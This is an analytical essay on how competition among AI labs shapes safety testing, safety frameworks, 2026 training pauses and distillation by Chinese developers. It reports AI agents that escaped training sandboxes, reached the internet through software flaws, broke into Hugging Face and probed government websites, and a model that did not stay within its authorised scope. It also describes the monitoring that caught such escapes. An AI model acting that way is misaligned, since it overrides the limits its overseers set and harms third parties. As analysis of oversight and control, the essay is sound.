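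OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, answered that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team thought a week had been enough but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was not the best approach. He had agreed with OpenAI's leaders in April that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the tests and had human evaluators ready in several cities before the model arrived.

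The fallback makes this less worrying, because OpenAI could have kept its launch date without releasing a model that failed the tests. Staff also expected GPT-4o to pass. However, the company's safety advisers, who were meant to judge the tests, were hurried too. The preparedness team had to warn them that they would have little time to study the results.

The people quoted blamed the rush on the launch date. None of them said a rival had caused it, and the article does not explain how OpenAI's leaders chose the date. OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, so competition with Google is a plausible reason for the timing, but companies without close rivals also set unrealistic deadlines. William Saunders, an engineer who had left OpenAI that February, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. OpenAI promised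 to allow more time in future.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to evaluate its new model o3, whereas GPT-4 had six months of tests. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, said of the more powerful new models, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

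The sources also complained about the quality of the tests. To learn what a determined attacker could get out of a model, testers have to retrain it on specialised dangerous material, which is slow and expensive. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports the newspaper's finding that OpenAI had done this only for older, weaker models. The safety report for o3-mini included such a result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model. OpenAI also sometimes tested a checkpoint, a version saved before training had finished, rather than the model it released. The company replied that the two were nearly identical.

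Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automation had made testing more efficient. Automation probably explains part of the change. Four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which relied on automated tests for every major model, with occasional "deep dives" such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. The company explained that it was releasing models more often because it could now improve them with less new training. Automated tests can finish overnight what would take people weeks, and testers of o3 could reuse work from o1, released four months earlier. The comparison with GPT-4 therefore exaggerates how much testing OpenAI gave up.

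Automated tests mostly check for dangers people have already thought of, and a short deadline leaves little time to look into a surprising result. OpenAI's rules let its safety advisers ask for a deep dive if the automated results are unclear. A company that allows only a few days for testing will struggle to do one without postponing the launch.

This is the best evidence that competition has shortened testing, because people involved in the testing gave competition as the reason. The Decoder and City AM name the competitors as Google, Meta and xAI, and Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* adds DeepSeek. Testers know how long they had, but they may know less about why their leaders chose the release date, so the evidence that testing got shorter is stronger than the evidence that competition was the cause.

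Testing can also suffer from a schedule unrelated to competition. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six because frequent rounds had left its staff too little time to improve their methods. Anthropic (2026) also lists lapses from the policy's first year, including one round that finished three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company reported these lapses itself and thought they posed minimal risk.

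### Safety reports after release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, which it published about three weeks later. When TechCrunch pointed out that the report was missing, Google replied that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model, and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that Google was launching models faster to keep up with the industry.

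Doshi gave competition as the reason for launching faster, but not as the reason the report was late. A late report also does not show that the testing was late. But for those three weeks anyone could use the model, and outsiders had to take Google's word that it was safe. Calling a release experimental does little to reduce the risk if the public can use it.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework also states that if another company releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI wrote more bluntly in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that "we may adjust our requirements".

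The framework sets four conditions:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the other company has released or developed such a system.
- OpenAI must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It must announce the change publicly.
- It must keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to prove it.

The clause covers safeguards and does not permit OpenAI to skip tests. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported criticism of the clause the day after the framework came out.

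Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 8 out of 10, and a rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards that score 2. If the other conditions hold, OpenAI could lower its own to 3. Another company with the same rule could do so too, but neither could use the other's decision as a reason to go lower. The clause therefore prevents companies from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other, but it lets the least careful developer determine roughly where everyone else ends up. An open-weight model that attackers can strip of its refusals would score close to 0.

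Supporters of a lead can argue from the condition about overall risk that keeping careless developers behind would protect the safeguards of careful ones. If OpenAI's model is much more capable than the rival's, the clause would not allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards, because doing so would give attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere. But if the rival's model is just as capable and anyone can download it, OpenAI could argue that weakening its own safeguards would add little danger.

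Critics can answer that OpenAI has written a race to the bottom into its safety rules, even if it has set a floor. They can also point to a less noticeable passage in the framework, under which OpenAI's safety advisers are to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when they decide whether any model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce that judgement publicly, so a competitor's carelessness could affect a decision without OpenAI ever invoking the clause.

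OpenAI still describes the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, so the clause may change.

### Anthropic's promise to pause if it is ahead

In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, it replaced that promise with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new policy separates what the company will do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

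In an appendix, Anthropic explains when it will still delay. If it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all its close competitors can make such an argument about their own models, Anthropic promises to match them and to delay until it does, but it does not promise to delay if any of them cannot.

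Anthropic says it gave up its old promise for the same reason that Schmidt opposed a pause in 2023. If one developer stopped while others continued, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it was likely enough to prepare for.

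GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes another reason for the change. Anthropic was concerned that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, because doing so could force it to accept very costly safeguards or even a pause. Separating the assessment of risk from the duty to stop could make the assessments more honest, but a finding of danger may then have no automatic consequence.

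Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise it, and that earlier versions warned this might happen if other developers made no similar commitments. He accepts that Anthropic had let people believe it would pause even if other developers didn't. The old promise was therefore weaker than many people thought, although breaking it would have required a public change of policy.

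Anthropic's promise to delay will rarely apply. It covers only highly capable models, which the policy links to AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. It also requires Anthropic to have a significant lead over every competitor, and the leading American laboratories have often been only weeks apart. A two-year lead over China would not trigger the promise if OpenAI or Google were about to build a similar model. Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is significant, and therefore when its duty to delay ends.

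Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allow for restraint more explicitly without requiring it. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could pause even where the appendix does not call for it. Version 3.4, from July, keeps this clarification and states that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in such cases. It also narrows the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic would not count as crossed if AI tools made research much faster but other obstacles kept overall progress constant.

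The Anthropic policy is the clearest example supporters of a lead have of a company promising more caution when it is ahead. Critics can also cite it, because a company widely seen as one of the most careful weakened a promise when it expected a race. Both readings are correct. The policy is good evidence of how Anthropic expects competition to affect it, but weaker evidence of what a lead achieves, because Anthropic has promised to slow down while it is far enough ahead but has not ruled out working quickly to get there.

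### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all delayed some of their work in the months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

| Step | Announced or reported in 2026 | Apparent trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run | 18 August | The attack on Hugging Face; signs that its model Astra was critically dangerous at hacking |
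| Anthropic suspends its riskier training environments for several weeks | 31 August | Probably its own models' break-ins |
| Meta delays a Muse model | 15 September | Safety and security concerns |
| OpenAI pauses training of its latest models | Late September | Agents that reached the internet or probed government websites |
| OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

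OpenAI gave the most detail, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company said that right after the attack it stopped using its frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, and that it let each kind of work resume only after checking it. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. It wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

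OpenAI gave two reasons, the attack and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking under the Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A rule written sixteen months earlier therefore called for some caution, which is a point in favour of written safety policies. But OpenAI did not stop everything, and it continued some Astra training and tests that met its new security standard.

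OpenAI could have responded sooner to its agents, which had already turned a software repository tool into a message board and used a previously unknown flaw in the tool to reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Nobody has shown that the company ignored these signals because of competition. Its monitoring focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run that used tools.

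OpenAI used the delay to improve its monitoring, extending automated checks to all such training and tests of its strongest models. This added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. OpenAI then replayed the July attack with the new monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face in the original attack. OpenAI ran this test itself, using an attack its engineers already knew about.

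In September, a model in training exploited an error in network settings to reach the internet. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a member of staff began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI paused more of its work soon afterwards. The Press Trust of India attributed that pause to this escape, while the Associated Press attributed it to an incident over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

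The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was different, because it followed OpenAI's internal tests. Reuters, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved a release planned for October. The testing worked, since the company found a problem and did not release the model. But OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra only a few weeks earlier, so it still had a new flagship to sell, and waiting cost it less than it would have cost a company with an ageing product.

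Anthropic described its suspended environments in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It also halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. The most likely cause of the halt is that its models had broken into three organisations during such tests, which it had disclosed a month earlier.

ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg mentioned Meta's delay while arguing that the industry did not need to slow down together. In some race models, the follower takes the most risk. Meta's decision to delay is an exception, because Meta has not had the leading AI model. This is a single case, and the evidence is mainly Zuckerberg's own account.

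Governments have also held up releases. According to Axios, the Trump administration was still debating in June how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of concerns about safety and national security. By September, the White House was pushing for speed instead. NDTV reports that President Trump told AI leaders that American laboratories should not slow down because "whoever wins AI, wins", and that his main concern was China.

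### Whether a lead made the pauses possible

A lead may still have made these decisions easier, even if the companies did not mention it. OpenAI's two-week pause was about as long as some of the gaps between leading American models earlier in the year, so the company could have lost first place. Anthropic suspended part of its training during the same summer, which reduced that risk for both. No evidence has emerged that they coordinated, but the overlap suggests that several companies can slow down at once after a shared scare, even if none of them has a long lead.

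The pauses had little effect on releases as a whole. Ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September, according to a count by the newspaper Nikkei that NDTV cites. NDTV counts at least 10 to 12 American models, variants and special versions that month. Both counts include minor updates, and most of the work on these releases was done before the pauses, so the counts can't show how much the pauses delayed the next generation of models.

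Pausing training slows the development of the next model, but delaying a release may not, because the company can keep using the finished model for its own research. AI Frontiers noted in August 2025 that OpenAI had a model with gold-medal ability in a leading mathematics competition and did not plan to release it for months. Keeping such a model private could give defenders time to prepare, but it could also give the company an advantage over its rivals. Outsiders would therefore have trouble telling whether a company was withholding a model out of caution or to get ahead.

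The restraint continued into the autumn, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described pausing training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra "when we need more time to meet our safety standards". The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape this isolation. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases but did not estimate by how much.

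A company racing without restraint would avoid these burdens. But OpenAI accepted them only after a public failure, and a company can drop voluntary rules when its competitors get closer. A better test of restraint would be whether a company that has had no recent accident accepts a delay that loses it first place.

### American rivals and Chinese ones

If a competitor influenced the launch date of GPT-4o, it was almost certainly American. OpenAI shortened its testing of the model in spring 2024, and no Chinese open-weight model matched GPT-4o until that December.

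Competition from China is a more plausible cause in 2025. After DeepSeek released R1 that January, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward. This is direct evidence that a Chinese competitor changed an American lab's schedule. It doesn't show that OpenAI shortened its tests, although an earlier release leaves less time for testing unless the tests are already finished. Three months later, the people who described the shorter tests mostly named American companies.

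A longer lead over China would also affect the two safety policies differently. OpenAI's clause could apply to a dangerous Chinese open-weight model, so keeping such models further behind would give the company less reason to weaken its safeguards. Anthropic's promise to delay depends on its nearest competitor, which is usually American, so a longer lead over China would seldom trigger it.

On the evidence so far, competition among American companies has shortened testing more than competition with China has. Competition with China has had more influence on whether the US government requires any testing. Since 2023, officials and companies have cited it as a reason not to adopt binding rules. Without such rules, each laboratory decides how long its testers get.

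## Whether racing raises the level that open models later reach

When closed developers race, they reach dangerous capabilities sooner, but the public can download a model with those capabilities only after an open-weight developer has reached them too. If open-weight developers made all their progress independently, a race between OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't change when that happened. If they only copied closed developers, the open version would arrive a month earlier for each month the race saved.

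Anthropic partly supports its critics on this point, since it cites distillation as one reason Chinese models stay close to American ones. The more distillation accounts for the small gap, the more an American company that races ahead also speeds up the Chinese models it is worried about.

### How followers gain from a leader

Fast-following means progressing more cheaply by working behind a leader. The best-documented method is distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. A developer can target particular skills by choosing which prompts to give the other model (CNAS, 2026).

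Distillation saves so much because a follower that trains on a stronger model's finished solutions can skip much of the trial and error that produced them. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains that developers at the frontier have no better model to copy and have nearly exhausted the text on the internet, so they rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. American companies spend more than half their computing power on this and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest one, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

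Training on a stronger model's outputs transfers some abilities better than others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller Qwen models trained on its outputs. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 71.5% on GPQA, a set of science questions. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 94.3% and 62.1%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 83.9% and 33.8%. The smallest model kept most of R1's math score but less than half of its science score. Epoch AI also expects followers to need their own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task.

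Followers also copy methods, which they learn from papers, gossip and new colleagues. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of o1's computing power, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

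Knowing that an idea works helps other laboratories, because they put more effort into it once one laboratory has succeeded. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. An anonymous source quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT. This is one person's opinion, but it suggests that a leader can influence what its followers attempt as well as how quickly they succeed.

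Data also gets cheaper with time. ChinaTalk reports that frontier laboratories pay a premium for the newest datasets and training environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises), and that sellers often offer them to more buyers at far lower prices some months later. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* suggests that a laboratory may be some months behind because it gets the data later, not because its research is worse. It also relays a view that DeepSeek supplies a strong open model and other Chinese companies improve it with further training. If so, whatever DeepSeek learns from American laboratories soon reaches those companies too.

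Staff movement probably helps followers less, because people move in both directions. Researchers leave OpenAI for smaller laboratories such as France's Mistral AI, but the richest companies also hire from poorer ones. Epoch AI puts early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at about twice those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for prices. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

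Most of these channels require a company to make its work public. If it builds a stronger model in secret, competitors have no outputs to learn from, though a departing researcher or a thief could still take the methods. A race to release products therefore helps open-weight developers more than a race to build models in secret.

### How much distillation Anthropic alleges

Anthropic has given the most detailed figures. According to Toner's (2026) Senate testimony, the company's February report attributed more than 16 million interactions through over 24,000 accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax was responsible for about 13 million of those interactions and concentrated on programming by AI agents.

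In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba collected 151 million of them, in three months according to 80,000 Hours, and concentrated on software engineering and long tasks. The September total is about eleven times February's, but it covers different companies, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting distillation, so comparing the totals doesn't show how fast distillation grew.

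These are large amounts of training data. Epoch AI calculates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into another model, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. Some of that data may not have been useful. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert thinks distillation can help a lab catch up much faster, but finds the likely impact of the three campaigns in the February report very mixed. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* says that one model's outputs can interact unpredictably with another's earlier training and don't always improve it.

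Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's totals, but there is independent evidence that the practice is common. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. The documents mostly concern smaller, cheaper systems, and Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

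### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has made the most careful attempt to convert distillation into months. As ChinaTalk describes it, the estimate has three steps:

1. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese rent abroad.
2. Given how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
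3. Evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1 suggests that distillation wins back about 6.5 of those months.

The remaining 6.5 months match current measurements of the US lead. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so by IFP's figures each doubling of computing power is worth 3.25 months. At that rate, winning back 6.5 months would take two doublings, or four times as many chips.

Older figures suggest that 13 months is about right for the second step. *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025) cites research by MIT and Epoch which found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance halved every eight to nine months from 2012 to 2023. It also cites an estimate that the computing power required for top models doubles every six months. If both trends continue, a laboratory's effective computing power doubles about every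 3.5 months. A laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power would then need about 14 months to reach the leader's present level.

That calculation assumes the follower's methods improve as fast as the leader's. If the follower learns some of those methods from the leader, even the 14 months include some copying, and China would be further behind if it worked entirely alone. The same is probably true of IFP's 13 months.

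The ratio of 16 is less certain. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis in which the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China had 14%, a ratio of 5.3. The next table applies IFP's 3.25 months per doubling to each ratio and assumes that China is actually 6.5 months behind.

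| American advantage in computing power | Source | Expected lead in months | Months won back | Share won back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | IFP | 13 | 6.5 | 50% |
| 9 times | Parrack | 10.3 | 3.8 | 37% |
| 5.3 times | Federal Reserve | 7.8 | 1.3 | 17% |

IFP's comparison of laboratories is closer to what we need than the Federal Reserve's ratio, which covers whole countries and includes chips that no frontier laboratory uses. Still, the share that China appears to win back falls by two-thirds between the first row and the last, even though nothing about distillation has changed.

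RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run, which is another reason for caution. A Chinese company could put most of its chips into one excellent model and have too few left to serve customers. Its best model would then be less than 13 months behind without any distillation, and IFP would be attributing some of the effect of concentrating chips to distillation. A company can concentrate its chips only so far, because new models also require experiments. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs.

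The third step has the weakest evidence. In the R1 experiments, distillation cut the pre-training computing power needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. IFP's factor of four is compatible with Epoch AI's view that distillation gives several-fold savings across a broad set of tasks, but Epoch AI calls its own evidence shoddy. DeepSeek could also train the Qwen models on R1's full reasoning, whereas the closed American laboratories now hide their models' full reasoning.

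Other estimates are rougher. The publication that reported Anthropic's 180 million messages put the gap at three to six months, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told it that the gap could almost double without distillation. MTS Live's *America First* relays a breakdown of Kimi K3's progress that Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, shared just after the model's release. MTS Live concludes that slower American progress would probably slow open models elsewhere too, but it doesn't know how confident Leech is in his figures and calls its own argument speculation. ChinaTalk starts from IFP's 6.5 months and adds a little for cheaper data, theft and borrowed ideas, so its estimate doesn't independently confirm IFP's.

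### What racing does to the open version

A simple formula connects these estimates to racing. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose racing brings a closed capability forward by d months, and followers inherit a share a of that gain. Then:

open version arrives earlier by a × d months

interval between closed and open grows by (1 − a) × d months

In the earlier example, a leader six months ahead reaches a dangerous ability in July 2027 instead of January 2028 because it races.

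| Share inherited (a) | Closed version | Open version | Open version arrives earlier by | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No racing | January 2028 | July 2028 | – | 6 months |
| 1 | July 2027 | January 2028 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | July 2027 | April 2028 | 3 months | 9 months |
| 0 | July 2027 | July 2028 | 0 months | 12 months |

If *a* is 1, racing gives defenders no extra time between the closed and open versions, and everyone faces the danger six months sooner. If *a* is 0, defenders get six more months with the closed model, and the public can download a model with the same ability no sooner than they could have without racing. The case for racing to keep a lead therefore depends on *a* being close to 0.

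In the middle case, each side is partly right. Software companies with early access to the closed model would have nine months instead of six to find and fix flaws. But anyone preparing without the model, such as a government passing a law or a laboratory developing a vaccine, would have three months less. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, being three months further along would put open models about 3.5 points higher on any given date.

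IFP estimates that distillation closes half of the existing gap, but the value of a depends on what happens when the leader speeds up. IFP's figures are consistent with at least two values, so a is not necessarily 0.5.

Suppose the follower would be 13 months behind without distillation. The leader then gains six months by racing while the follower's chips stay the same, so the gap without distillation grows to 19 months. If distillation always halves the gap, the follower ends up 9.5 months behind and reaches the ability three months earlier than it would have without the racing, so a is 0.5. If distillation is instead always worth four times as many chips, it still shortens the gap by 6.5 months. The follower is then 12.5 months behind and reaches the ability on the same date as it would have without the racing, so a is 0.

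The first assumption seems more realistic, because followers can gain more by imitating a stronger model. But a model much smaller than the one it imitates can acquire only some of the larger model's abilities, so followers with few chips may not be able to keep closing half of a widening gap.

The formula also leaves out rivalry. If American haste leads Chinese companies or their government to put more effort into AI, as some critics of racing fear, the open version could arrive earlier than it would through copying alone. In principle, *a* could be greater than 1.

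### Would Chinese laboratories get there anyway?

Chan and many others point out that Chinese laboratories are constrained mainly by computing power and money, not talent. Judging by papers at NeurIPS, the main AI conference, more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin. DeepSeek has invented efficient methods, such as multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. On this view, Chinese laboratories would reach the same capabilities without American help.

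Chinese laboratories would probably reach the ability eventually. IFP's calculation assumes so, putting them about 13 months behind the Americans at each level without distillation. But a concerns when they reach it. Racing affects the open version unless they would reach the ability on the same date however early the Americans did.

The history of reasoning models supports both sides. DeepSeek published R1 just over four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, which suggests that OpenAI's success made other laboratories hurry. But Cloutier and colleagues note that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was already publishing research on letting models use more computing power for each answer. If OpenAI had released o1-preview six months earlier, R1 would probably have come earlier too, though perhaps not by the full six months.

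There is also little reason to think that scarce chips make laboratories more inventive overall. Shortages push them towards efficiency, but testing new ideas also takes chips. Epoch AI observes that OpenAI and Google developed scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots.

Some Chinese AI leaders see dependence on other companies' models as a problem. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling any outside company's models. *The Information* reported that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost also reported that he banned it because distillation could help ByteDance keep closing the gap but would hardly let it get ahead. If other Chinese laboratories follow his example, they should gain less from American progress, but American companies could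 eventually face competitors who no longer need their models.

### Inventions that flow back

The leader can also learn from followers. American laboratories read Chinese papers and can study Chinese open-weight models in detail. According to MTS Live, Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that are now central to American models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a claim in the *South China Morning Post* that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

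This weakens the claim that China only copies, but it does not make American racing harmless, because a laboratory that invents useful methods can still benefit from a competitor's faster progress. When ideas flow both ways, American racing helps Chinese developers, and some of their progress then helps American ones. The exchange speeds up both sides and may do little to change the gap between them.

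### A gap that moves in cycles

Cloutier and colleagues think the gap between open and closed models follows a cycle in which a closed laboratory makes a breakthrough and jumps ahead, then other laboratories work out what it did and catch up. They combine benchmark scores into an index on which the best result of each era is 100. At the start of the first era, the open-weight Llama 2 was 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo. DeepSeek's R1 was 12.1 points behind when it was released early in the reasoning era, and an update closed that gap in May 2025.

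This pattern makes *a* hard to estimate from a short period. Followers have copied little of a breakthrough just after it happens, so *a* looks close to 0, but they may have copied nearly all of it just before the next one, when *a* looks close to 1. A fair estimate would have to cover at least one complete cycle.

Trends from 2026 show the difficulty. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox and an advocate for open models, fitted curves to METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla found this length doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would overtake closed ones in roughly a year. Copying alone could not produce that result, because a developer that has caught up has nothing left to copy. However, Mozilla's trends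 may reflect the second half of a cycle, when open models are catching up.

CAISI reached the opposite conclusion using different tests. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older, and that the gap between American and Chinese models was widening, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Neither trend is a good guide to a, because each reflects changes in chips, benchmarks and release timing as well as inherited progress.

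### What hidden reasoning may change

American companies are trying to reduce what others can learn from their models. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and use classifiers to detect people trying to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data collected by distillers by 90 to 99%. OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

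A 90% cut to the 180 million messages in Anthropic's September report would leave 18 million, more than the whole February total. A 99% cut would leave 1.8 million. The remaining data would also be less valuable, because a student model learns less from answers without reasoning. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new safeguards, which may cost the company 5 to 7% of its revenue.

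Hiding a closed model's reasoning protects some skills from being copied better than others. It works well for a mathematics problem whose answer is a single number, because most of what another model could learn is in the reasoning. It works less well for programming, because customers have to see the finished code and a developer copying the model can check that code by running tests. Programming also helps with hacking and AI research, so open models may continue to gain more from closed ones in these dangerous abilities than in AI as a whole.

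Early signs from November 2026 are hard to interpret. Ahmed reports that Z.ai had delayed its releases and DeepSeek was struggling with the new limits on distillation. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. But at about the same time, the American government had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Reuters linked Z.ai's delay to the shortage of chips. Artificial Analysis had also changed its index in ways that favoured American models. If Chinese models fall further behind this winter, fewer chips and less distillation will both be plausible causes.

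### How to measure the inherited share

Followers learn from closed models and change course after a leader's breakthroughs, so a is very likely above 0. It is probably below 1 on average, because Chinese laboratories also make progress that does not depend on when American laboratories advance. A value of 0.5 is a reasonable working guess, but no one has measured it.

The most direct measurement would use many separate abilities, such as solving a certain kind of mathematics problem or exploiting a certain kind of software flaw. For each one, researchers would estimate when closed models should have reached it on the previous trend, then check whether open models also reached it early when closed ones did. If closed models beat the trend by four months on average and open models by two, *a* would be about 0.5. Researchers would have to allow for anything that speeds up both groups, such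 as a new idea from a university, because it would inflate the estimate of *a*.

ByteDance's ban offers a way to separate the effect of distillation from that of chip access. If laboratories that relied heavily on Claude fall behind after the new safeguards while ByteDance does not, and all have similar access to chips, the likely cause is the loss of distillation. This comparison would show how much distillation helps followers, but not how much they gain from published methods or from seeing that something works.

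Claude Mythos Preview may provide another test of how much open models depend on access to closed models' outputs. From April 2026, while Anthropic restricted access to it, competitors had proof that such a model was possible but few chances to learn from its outputs. If open models take much longer to match it than they took to match publicly available closed models, access to outputs was probably important. If they take about as long, much of a must come through other channels, and blocking distillation will do less to keep an American race from speeding up open models. Anthropic released a related model, Fable 5, to the public in June, so the test is clearest for the abilities that Fable's safeguards kept from ordinary users.

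## Whether the leaders can slow down and keep the lead

If Chinese developers speed up when American ones do because they learn from American models, they should also slow down somewhat when the Americans slow down. Caution would then shrink the American lead less than it seems to. Since September 2026, Dario Amodei has argued that American developers should use part of their lead to move more cautiously, and Anthropic has begun to do so on a small scale. Some critics think he is giving the lead away, while others think the delays are far too short to make anyone safer.

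### The September plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks companies to slow the growth of capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. One of his reasons is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He thinks this has made progress drastically faster since the summer. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

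Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can now study dangerous behavior. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment.

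His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks sometimes have supervisors working inside them in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

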